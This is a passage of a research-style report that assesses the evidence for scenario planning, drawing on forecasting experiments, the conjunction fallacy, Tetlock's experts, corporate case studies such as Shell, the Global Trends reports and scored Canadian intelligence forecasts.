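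In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities connected with a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But in Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), reading scenarios made students more confident. The 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

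Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two studies also measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek separated how confident people felt from how uncertain they thought the outcome was, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected this perceived uncertainty. Someone can widen her range and feel surer of it at the same time, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

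Neither result measures accuracy, though. Widening a forecaster's 90% ranges would improve them if they contain the outcome only half the time, but would only make them less informative if they already contain it 90% of the time.

Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts who were advising on real investments. They ran one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which had to plan highways, rail lines and ports for the next thirty years. The invited participants included chief executives of freight carriers, transport executives at large firms and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert said which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer.

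In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario and voted with poker chips on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. The experts answered the original questions again after each stage.

At an ocean port, 69% of the experts' judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, 55% had changed, also with no detectable shift in overall confidence. The agencies wanted advice from everyone, so there was no control group without scenarios. Some experts would surely have changed their answers anyway after a day of argument with colleagues, or from answering the same question twice, and the researchers can't tell how many.

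### What scenarios do to choices

The clearest change in the workshops was towards flexibility. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure and decide later. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time afterwards, while the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23% of choices. The questionnaire described how flexible each option was, so after a day spent on uncertainty, some experts may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

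In the morning sessions, when each expert at the port had seen only one scenario, changes of mind tended to follow the group's votes on which investments would be useful in that scenario. When an expert's group had voted an investment useful, 63% of changes were in its favour. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69% were against it. Some of this agreement is circular, because the same experts cast the votes. But the scenarios were assigned at random, and the one each expert read seems to have affected what they recommended for the real future. Whoever chooses the scenario for a client may therefore have some influence over the client's decision. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the group as a whole.

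*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. They explored the options with a computer tool that presented the future to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, meaning ones that perform well across the whole range of possible futures. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to that group's attention to the worst cases.

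Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely the worst cases are. Suppose a cautious strategy yields 60 in every future, and a bold one yields 100 if fish stocks recover and 10 if they don't. The bold strategy has the better average whenever the chance of recovery is above 56%. At 70% it averages 73, so a manager who switches to the cautious strategy after reading about a collapse gives up 13 on average. That may be a reasonable trade for safety, but the manager can't know how much they are giving up without a probability, and many scenario planners refuse to give one.

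Two other experiments tested whether scenarios improve decisions. One, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), involved 252 graduate management students. Those who used scenario planning showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as gains instead of losses. They also rated the quality of their own decisions higher than students who used traditional planning tools rated theirs. The framing result is more convincing because it doesn't rely on students judging their own decisions.

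In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) also relied on people's opinions of their own decisions. They gave 11 employees of a manufacturer and 36 engineering students ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, using a report on costs and carbon footprints. Everyone then rated their own decision-making on 16 statements, such as "I used a structured approach". In a second round with new concepts, 28 of the 47 also received two future scenarios for each concept.

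The scenario group's scores changed more favourably than the control group's on six of seven decision-making practices, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On three of those six, the scenario group's scores stayed level or fell slightly, while the control group's fell further. The two statements that came closest to significance concerned understanding the context and using qualitative criteria. With 16 statements tested at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result on average, so two results that fell short of significance are weak evidence. Parolin and colleagues call their findings initial evidence and recommend a larger trial.

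Parolin and colleagues also describe an earlier study of four companies, by Bodin, Chermack and Coons, in which managers who had done scenario planning became less spontaneous, more intuitive and more dependent on other people in their decisions. They point out that nobody can say whether these changes are for better or worse.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

The idea that added detail makes a future feel more probable goes back to *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, giving an average answer of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability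 of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations between the two powers, giving an average of 0.47%.

The two averages can't both be right, because an invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the chance of such a flood anywhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of one caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

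Tversky and Kahneman think that a plausible cause changes the question people answer. People find it hard to judge how likely two events are to both happen. They find it much easier to imagine that Russia has invaded Poland and ask whether relations would then break down. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance of an invasion and, if it happens, a 40% chance that it would end relations. The chance of both is 0.4%. But she has 40% in mind, and if she starts there and adjusts downwards, she may stop too soon.

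An experiment on heart attacks supports this account. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second was wrongly rated as more probable by 58% of them. Tversky and Kahneman then gave the age to a different man, which broke the link between age and illness without changing the probabilities, and the share making the error fell to 29%.

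Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, as does a client who receives a finished scenario. *Burdensome Details*, an online essay that applies the Istanbul result to futurists, warns that learning to catch the error in a side-by-side comparison does not fix the underlying problem. The client would have to write a version without the scenario's details herself, for example by asking how likely relations are to break down for any reason, and estimate that probability before reading the scenario.

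Scenarios also favour some outcomes over others, because a story conveys a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan that works, better than an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If twenty separate things could each ruin a project and each has a 3% chance, the project has a 46% chance of failing, but no single story about its failure would be convincing. Tversky and Kahneman still saw uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

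Schoemaker used this criticism to defend scenarios. He suggested that they work by exploiting one bias to counteract another. An overconfident manager ignores most of what could happen, and a vivid story makes one of the ignored outcomes seem more likely. But the two errors would have to be about the same size to cancel out, and no client knows the size of either. Schoemaker's 1993 experiments did not test the idea directly. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), replying to him and other critics, say that they have since tested it in a controlled experiment. They treat their result, and the fact that the transport experts' confidence did not change, as evidence against the idea, but not enough to refute it.

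### Tetlock's experts and the breakup of Canada

The conjunction fallacy makes a single story seem too likely, and Philip Tetlock found that imagining a whole set of scenarios can make all of them seem too likely. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked political experts to imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how the Japanese economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert on Canada gave probabilities that added up to 158%.

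In Tetlock's explanation, an expert starts with a vague possibility, "Canada breaks up", and replaces it with specific paths, such as Quebec leaving, after which the Atlantic provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta turns towards the United States. Each path is vivid and she finds new reasons to believe it, so she raises its probability, then does the same for the next. To keep her probabilities consistent, she would have to lower others by the same amount, but by then she can no longer keep all the alternatives in mind.

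A client could not fix this by scaling the numbers back to 100%, because most of the probability would stay on whatever the exercise described in most detail. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada holds together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, she gives 70% to its holding together and 22% to each of four ways of breaking up, which adds up to 158%. Rescaled, the chance of a breakup is 88/158, or 56%, nearly three times her original figure. Canada held together, so her Brier score on that question would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.31.

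The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but this evidence comes from two subjects, and an unlikely event can fail to happen even if the experts were right to raise its probability. It is therefore weaker evidence than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens.

The error was most common among "foxes" working in their own specialism. Foxes are Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, and they were generally his better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one theory, avoided the error because they dismissed the odd scenarios. Most clients would pick well-informed, open-minded people for a scenario workshop, but these are the people whose probability estimates the workshop is most likely to distort. An official who reads about five separate routes to an AI catastrophe and is then asked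 for the total risk could make a similar error.

### When scenarios made forecasts worse

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. A computer had generated every chart as random variation around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the charts. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong wording. All the students then decided how many units of each product to make, with a total factory capacity of 750 units.

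| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The scenarios made the forecasts over a third less accurate and the production decisions worse. They didn't correct overconfidence either. Students in all three groups answered as if demand varied far less than it did. Forecasting software, given the same charts, had an average error of 10.7.

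The scenarios seem to have done damage by compounding a mistake people already make when they extend a chart by eye, which is to give too much weight to the last point. One of the products had averaged about 122 units a week but fell to 99 in the latest week. That fall was pure chance, but students tend to read it as the start of a decline. The pessimistic scenario, about a dispute with a supplier, then appears to explain the fall, while students discount the optimistic one because it contradicts the fall. This gives them two apparent reasons to expect low demand, the fall and the pessimistic scenario, though neither is a sound reason.

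The equation that Goodwin and colleagues fitted to the forecasts shows the size of the effect. If d is the latest figure minus the product's average, then for the less variable products

forecast = 122.7 + 1.06d without scenarios, and

forecast = 126.0 + 1.52d with scenarios.

For this product, d is about −22.6. The equation gives a forecast of 99 without scenarios and 92 with them, when the right answer is 125. The researchers inferred from this pattern that students were ignoring one of the scenarios, but did not observe it directly. They did check that the harm to production decisions came from bad forecasts. When they recalculated each student's production plan using the software's forecasts instead of the student's, the groups no longer differed significantly.

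The scenarios in this experiment contained no information about demand, because the computer had already fixed it. So the experiment shows that people fail to ignore an irrelevant story, but not how a well-informed story would affect their forecasts. The students couldn't tell that the stories were irrelevant, and rated them 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in making their forecasts. These ratings are a good reason to distrust client satisfaction as a measure of foresight. They also weaken the evidence from experiments in which people judged the quality of their own decisions.

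Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Goodwin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol added optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios to charts. The scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people predicting how long a task would take concentrated on the optimistic scenario and disregarded the pessimistic one.

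*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports a different problem, that people's forecasts for one scenario can depend on whether they have also read another. In two experiments, people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a given best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. Those who had read both scenarios made more extreme forecasts for each, and were more confident in them, than those who had read only one.

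A developer might commission forecasts of a model's risk with and without extra safeguards. If the contrast effect also applies to these forecasts, a forecaster who gives both numbers will exaggerate the gap between them, making the safeguards look more effective than they are. The developer could easily avoid this by asking different people for each number.

### The case against judging scenarios by experiment

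Experiments that compared people's answers with a known truth or with later events have mostly produced unfavourable results for scenarios. Experiments with favourable results measured people's choices, attention or opinions of their own decisions. Defenders of scenario planning have several replies.

The most fundamental objection is that laboratory experiments leave out the complexity that scenarios are meant to help people deal with. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who argued in 1977 that an organisation's behaviour depends on the complexity of its surroundings, so an experimenter who simplifies those surroundings removes what she wanted to study.

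This is a fair objection to judging Shell by the demand experiment. Wack would have left next week's sales of a phone with stable demand to forecasters. His scenarios also took months of work with managers, whereas the students in the experiment read two paragraphs. The transport study has a similar limit, as Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge. Its experts used scenarios once and did not have to answer for their recommendations, while a company such as Shell uses scenarios continually.

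The objection is weaker for much of the foresight that governments commission about AI, because a few people build the scenarios in workshops and many more receive them as a document. Experiments in which people simply read a scenario match those readers' situation quite well. The objection also applies to the favourable results, so anyone who dismisses the demand experiment because its subjects were students in a single session has to dismiss Meissner and Wulf's experiment too.

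Ahti Salo argues in *On the Boundaries of Experimental Research on Scenario Planning* that, because organisations differ so much, researchers need a rapidly growing number of cases to learn which procedure works in which setting. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose scenario planning had a large benefit, raising the share of a company's big decisions that turn out well from 50% to 60%. If each company contributed one decision, a researcher would need about 385 companies with scenarios and 385 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. That many companies are unlikely to let researchers choose at random which of them use scenarios.

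Derbyshire and colleagues accept most of these difficulties but still want more experiments. They recommend testing one part of the process at a time, judging by the accumulated evidence, and using case studies as well. They also argue that decades of demand from companies and governments suggest scenario planning is more than a fad. That argument is weak because people who find scenarios helpful will keep buying them whether or not they help, as the students' ratings show.

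In 2025 Derbyshire and colleagues published a controlled experiment in which they adapted Intuitive Logics, a popular method of building scenarios, to lead risk assessors to expect surprising, extreme outcomes. They report that the adaptation works. But Tetlock's experts would also do very well by that measure, since they came to take all sorts of unlikely things seriously. Whether the adaptation improves judgement depends on whether extreme outcomes then happen about as often as the assessors expect, and checking that requires counting real events.

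Research that combines scenario planning with AI is at an early stage. Chermack and colleagues edited a journal's special issue on scenario planning in 2026 and received several papers on AI, but none got through the editorial and review process.

The Good Judgment Project offers a better model for testing scenarios, because its forecasters answered dated questions that the organisers later scored. Collins's *Better forecasting* reports that the project gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to explore their assumptions, identify what drives events and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them to check that their probabilities added up to 100%, the step that Tetlock's experts on Canada had missed. Collins considers the training a rare case in which teaching people about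 their biases improved their judgement, but does not assess the scenario course separately.

A ministry that buys AI scenarios could run a similar test on its own staff. It would give the scenarios to a randomly chosen half of its analysts and ask all of them the same thirty questions about the coming year. A year later, it could compare the two groups' Brier scores without publishing the scenarios or the forecasts.

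## Observed results of scenario planning in firms and governments

Organisations almost never choose at random which managers get scenarios. Most of the evidence from real firms and governments therefore compares organisations that chose to invest in foresight with others that didn't, or consists of stories from successful users. Reviewers have been slow to sort this evidence. Nielsen writes in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* that earlier reviews mostly classified techniques for building scenarios.

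### Do firms with better foresight earn more?

A 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth, a higher return on capital and higher profitability. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may simply be more likely to use it. A firm close to bankruptcy, for example, can't spare managers for workshops.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring foresight first and performance seven years later. In autumn 2008 they invited 467 large European multinationals to complete a survey, and 83 gave usable answers. Managers rated their own firm's foresight on 35 items, such as whether it scans for new technology, and its need for foresight on ten more, such as how predictable its competitors are. The researchers converted each set of answers into a score from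 one to four. They called a firm "vigilant" if its foresight matched its need, "neurotic" if it had more than it needed, and "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it had less.

In 2015 the vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with an industry average of 12%. Their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth. EDHEC says the study "clearly demonstrates" that companies benefit a great deal from preparing for the future. An association of professional futurists gave the study an award.

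Rohrbeck and Kum's study doesn't clearly show that vigilance improves a firm's performance. They checked whether the vigilant firms were already doing well, and found that in 2008 the best performers were less prepared than the worst. But firms that are doing unusually badly tend to recover, which could partly explain why 40% of vigilant firms had moved up a performance group by 2015, compared with 9% of the others. Recovery alone would only bring them back to average, but they ended up above it. Good management could also explain that, since able managers in a bad year might both study their surroundings carefully and turn the firm round.

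The samples were also small. Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for 70 firms and market values for only 42. If 36% of those 42 were vigilant, as in the full sample, the vigilant group had about 15 firms. Its average growth of 75% could have come from 14 firms growing by the average 25% and one growing by 775%. Rohrbeck and Kum counted any difference of more than 15% as significant, which isn't a statistical test. Between two groups of 14 firms, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 15 percentage points about a third of the time. It would produce a gap as large as the one between 63% and 24% only a few per cent of the time, so that result probably isn't due to chance alone.

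Thirteen firms have no profit figures, and some of them may have failed or been bought. If foresight leads firms to take big risks, and those that lose drop out of the data, the results from the remaining firms will overstate the benefits of foresight.

Firms with low or moderate foresight could still count as "vigilant" if their managers reported little need for more. At least nearly a fifth of the vigilant firms qualified this way, since 36% of all firms were vigilant but only 29% reached the upper two levels of foresight. The "neurotic" firms, which had more foresight than they needed, did worst on market value, losing 6% on average. Even taken at face value, then, the study isn't evidence that a company should buy more foresight.

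Rohrbeck and Kum then looked for signs that foresight had caused the difference. They studied ten vigilant firms that had risen or stayed at the top, and five poorly prepared firms that had sunk to the bottom or stayed there. All these firms already fitted the theory. A vigilant firm that had declined, or an unprepared one that had prospered, would have been a better test. The researchers also did not check whether any firm's picture of the future had been correct, so a firm could score well on foresight even if its picture was entirely wrong.

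### How participants describe themselves

Other researchers have questioned the people in the workshops. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, gave 170 participants a questionnaire before and after scenario planning. The participants came from ten American organisations, although the subtitle mentions four companies. Another 44 people answered the same questions twice without doing any scenario planning. The scores run from one to five:

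| Decision style | Scenario group, before | Scenario group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent on others | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

These changes are very large, and Bodin and colleagues welcome them. They think participants became more intuitive because they had got better at piecing together information about their surroundings, but the questionnaire didn't measure that ability. Many clients would be alarmed to have paid for these changes, because a lower rational score means that people agreed less that they double-check their sources or make decisions "in a logical and systematic way". A higher intuitive score means that they agreed more that a decision should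 feel right, even without a rational reason.

The reported change in habits may not be real. The questionnaire is supposed to measure habits, which rarely change this much over a few workshops. The research team ran both the workshops and the survey, so participants may have described themselves in the way the workshops encouraged. The comparison group doesn't rule this out, because its members were volunteers who started out much less "rational" and had mostly worked for their organisations for longer.

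If the shift is real, its usefulness depends on the decision. Intuition tends to be reliable when people have had quick feedback on many similar cases, and long-range strategy provides little of that. A similar study, *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, found no significant change in participants' perceptions of their organisations' agility.

### Shell, UPS and the missing failures

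Shell is the most famous success story. *Scenario Building* (Clawson and Grayson 1996), a teaching note for business students, credits scenarios with helping to lift the company from seventh to second in its industry. This combines two claims, that Shell foresaw the 1973 oil shock and that it profited from doing so.

The first claim is mostly true. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973. In one, "Crisis Scenario", governments and companies respond too late to a looming energy gap, oil prices spiral upwards, and producer governments take tight control of the industry through nationalisation. This is close to what happened, but the team had expected the disruption in 1975, and it came two years earlier, during a war. Wack claimed to have prepared Shell for the crisis but not for its timing. Shell issued two more scenarios on the likelihood of a shortage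 nine months after the first six, about when the embargo began.

It's less clear that the scenario method deserves the credit. Knowing the oil market well may have mattered more. Madureira, who examined how foreseeable the shock was, pays tribute to Shell's Wack and Newland and to James Akins, an oil specialist at the US State Department, for guessing what was coming. Shell's earlier studies of the year 2000 had also pointed the same way.

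The evidence that scenarios caused Shell's rise in the rankings is weak. Most of Shell's decision centres did not act on the 1972 scenarios. Rankings of oil companies also depend on what happens to rivals. A company that owned less oil in the countries that nationalised would have risen without any scenarios. To show that the scenarios caused Shell's rise, someone would have to identify the decisions that Shell made because of them and estimate the resulting profit.

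Shell's reputation for scenario planning also rests on events after 1973. The magazine strategy+business says that scenario planning alerted Shell's directors to the price shock of 1979, the oil market's collapse in 1986, the fall of the Soviet Union, the rise of Muslim radicalism and growing public pressure on companies. But by 2013, Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates, as well as many narrower ones. If each round contained only two scenarios, and each had a 5% chance of seeming prophetic by luck, three or four would be expected to do so. The magazine's list leaves out the scenarios that didn't come true, so readers can't tell from it whether Shell did better than chance.

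According to MIT Sloan Management Review, a scenario called "Brave New World", about a deregulated and globalised market, convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail. In 2001 UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., gaining more than 3,500 shops. This is reasonable evidence that the scenario influenced the decision, but not that the purchase paid off or that UPS wouldn't have made it anyway. UPS had considered four scenarios, and a fair assessment would include what the other three led it to do.

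A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron provides better evidence for scenario planning. Its managers considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth and reduced their dependence on it, and the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. But other credit unions may have paid for similar protection against losing sponsors that then stayed healthy, and such cases go unreported. Their costs belong in the calculation too. If protection costs 2% of income a year and a sponsor fails once in a hundred years, credit unions spend an average of twice their annual income on protection for each one that is rescued. That may well be worth it to avoid bankruptcy, but a single rescue isn't enough to show that it is.

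### Forecasts that their own author graded

A project led by the futurist Joseph Coates provides a rarer kind of evidence, a complete list of a commissioned study's forecasts. Eighteen large organisations sponsored the three-year project in the 1990s. They knew that futurists prefer to offer a range of possibilities, but insisted that the team take its "best shot" at describing 2025. The result included 107 forecasts. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Coates's co-author Andy Hines (2009) judged 71 of them to be "on track", 8 "coming soon" and 4 "already happening", while 24 needed "a boost". He concluded that futurists are more accurate than people assume.

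About 15 years remained, however, so an "on track" rating was itself a forecast, and Hines gave it generously. One of the 107 forecasts was that people in advanced nations would use 66% as much energy as in 1990. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he marked it as on track because he saw a growing awareness of limits. He also marked the harvesting of Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions as on track. He was harsher on a forecast that machines' learning would "mimic or surpass" human learning. He thought that surpassing it needed a boost, but the forecast looks better now than it did then.

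Hines knew he might be biased, so he asked fellow futurists to grade the list as well. More than a dozen did, and their average grade was 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05. They differed most on global management and world tensions, which he ranked as the two most accurate categories and they ranked below average. When 2025 came, Washingtonian magazine (2025) found the same weakness in Coates's forecasts. Coates had expected a global currency and powerful international governing bodies, and had missed the rise of authoritarianism.

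Even the averages are hard to interpret. On the scale as Hines printed it, a forecast that had already come true gets 1 and one that is on track for 2025 gets 4 or 5, so an early success lowers the average. Many of the forecasts also used vague words such as "widespread" or "routine", a problem Hines includes among his main lessons. For example, the forecast that cars capable of 120 miles per gallon would be in widespread use by 2025 may be right or wrong depending on whether electric cars count.

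Hines compares his 66% with a check of 34 forecasts that the magazine *The Futurist* printed in 1967, of which 23 had come true 30 years later. Both figures lack a baseline. A list of safe statements would score higher than either, though daring forecasts could be more valuable even with a much lower score. Still, Hines checked old forecasts, which futurists rarely do. He explains that the work often belongs to the client, conditions change, and futurists have little incentive to look back.

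### Looking back on Global Trends

The US government's *Global Trends* reports are public, so anyone can check them. The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for American policymakers, published the first in 1997, and each looks 15 to 20 years ahead. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the reports for *Foreign Policy* in 2012, in an article quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012). They doubted that anyone could do much better than chance over such periods, but thought the council could at least state testable probabilities.

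One of their examples shows how hard it is to award credit. The 1997 report predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. The prediction came true because the United States invaded in 2003, and the council had written the report for the US government. Another prediction, of a multipolar world by 2025, is so general that it would be hard to prove wrong.

Without fixed questions, two people can read the same report and reach opposite verdicts. The Washington Times (2012) called the second report's treatment of terrorism its biggest miss, because the report came out months before the attacks of September 2001 and mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor a possible attack on American soil. Gregory Treverton, who was chairing the council in 2015, the year the report had tried to describe, judges in an essay on SMA's website that it did "pretty well", though with too much straight-line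 projection. NightWatch, a security newsletter carried by Townhall, tried to evaluate the 1997 report and spent much of its time working out what the sentences meant. The report relied heavily on the word "agendas" and never defined it.

The reviewers do agree that the typical mistake is to rely too heavily on current thinking and trends. Horowitz and Tetlock wrote, in a passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, that the reports tend to treat the conventional wisdom of the day as a blueprint for the future. EUISS's *What we got wrong* describes the same pattern in the EU security research institute's own work, where analysts focused too much on the present and overestimated current trends. Projecting trends is a respectable baseline, since most things do continue, but a government doesn't need a special unit to do it.

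Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to run experiments on its own methods, even if the chance of finding any improvement was only 10% or 20%. They reasoned that the experiments would cost millions, while the decisions involved cost billions. For example, experiments that cost $5 million and had a 10% chance of improving decisions about $10 billion of spending would break even on average if success made that spending 0.5% more valuable.

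This assumes that policymakers use the reports. *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), a reply on an international relations blog, expresses doubt that they do and warns that a more precise forecast might give them unfounded confidence. It also objects that a government acting on a forecast may prevent it from coming true. Horowitz and Tetlock themselves, quoted in Giddy Minds (2012), saw another benefit in writing the reports, which is that it brings intelligence analysts together with outside experts and makes officials think beyond the current week. That is plausible, but a workshop without a report might do this as well.

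Evaluations since then haven't produced a score. Wirtz and George (2022), in *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, examined the report on 2025 and identified several biases in its analysis. They complain that scholars and practitioners have spent little time finding out what makes such estimates accurate. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the unit that wrote the reports. Her office, ODNI, said in a fact sheet that the draft of the next edition violated professional standards of analysis and pushed a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said the draft's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. A published record of scored forecasts might not have saved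 the unit, but it would have let both sides argue about the reports' accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether the forecasts suit the president's priorities.

### The coverage test

Evaluators can judge a scenario set as a whole by asking whether events fell within its range. This coverage test resembles Wack's demand that a set should miss nothing important, and it avoids the unfairness of scoring each scenario separately.

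Shell's 1972 scenarios covered a sharp rise in the price of oil, but not a disruption as early as 1973.

The test's weakness is that a supplier can pass it by making the range enormous. In 1982, for example, the US economy shrank by 1.8%. Imagine that three suppliers had each offered a range for that year's growth, with a stated 90% chance of containing the result. Statisticians have a proper scoring rule for such ranges, called the interval score. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, which for a 90% range is 20 times the distance between the result and the nearest end. Lower is better:

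| Supplier | Range for growth | Contains −1.8%? | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% to 4% | no | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| B | −3% to 5% | yes | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | −20% to 20% | yes | 40 | 0 | 40 |

B and C both pass the coverage test, but C's range would have been too wide to be of any use to someone planning for 1982. C gets the same interval score as A, whose range was narrow but missed the outcome.

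Scenario planners could accept this rule more easily than a probability for each scenario, because a single probability for the whole set doesn't require a complete list of futures. A planner who gives a 90% chance that growth will fall between the lowest and highest scenarios leaves 10% for outcomes nobody imagined.

Coverage is harder to test when scenarios contain no numbers. In the method Bodin and colleagues used, participants pick two important uncertainties and make a scenario for each of the four combinations of high and low. If the uncertainties are, for example, the speed of AI progress and the strictness of regulation, every possible future fits one of the four scenarios. The set can then fail a coverage test only if something else, such as a war over chip factories, turns out to matter more, and people will disagree afterwards about whether it did.

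The research company Ipsos has published a review of this kind. In 2021 it considered a scenario called "Familiar Power" the most likely. Ipsos' *Fractured Power* reports that a more extreme scenario, with fragile states, intense competition between nations and unregulated technology, has emerged most strongly instead. Although its forecast of the most likely scenario was wrong, Ipsos takes the result as showing the power of scenario planning, because its set of scenarios had included the more extreme one.

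Shell's scenarios ranged from plentiful oil to a supply crisis, so whichever happened, they would have passed a coverage test, which checks only whether the outcome fell within the range. They were informative because the team judged that plentiful oil would take "three miracles", which a coverage test ignores.

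## Confidential intelligence forecasts that were scored

Reviewers of *Global Trends* had to work from vague sentences because the reports' writers had recorded no probabilities. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments of foreign affairs for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials, avoided this problem in secret forecasts. Alan Barnes, who ran its Middle East and Africa division, gave his analysts a fixed list of words for uncertainty, each with a number attached, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The analysts included the numbers in the internal versions of their reports, but clients received only the words.

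Barnes had already begun tracking outcomes when he met David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency. Mandel recalls in Policy Options that he offered to do the statistical analysis, and that the quality-control exercise then grew into a research programme. An early report, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), covered 1,422 forecasts.

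### From reports to scores

The main results come from Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, who scored the work of 15 analysts between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts classified every judgement in their reports as a forecast, a conditional forecast ("if X happens, Y is likely") or an explanation of something that had already happened. Their manager had the final say. Only unconditional forecasts went forward, and a forecast that appeared twice in a report counted once. Many of them dropped out on the way to a score:

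| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened. They judged separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. Where a forecast had no deadline, they used the period the report covered.

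The 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. In the formula from the start of this report, that is 0.016 for miscalibration, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.240 for the difficulty of the questions. Someone who knew only how often the events happened would have scored 0.240. Excluding 50-50 forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

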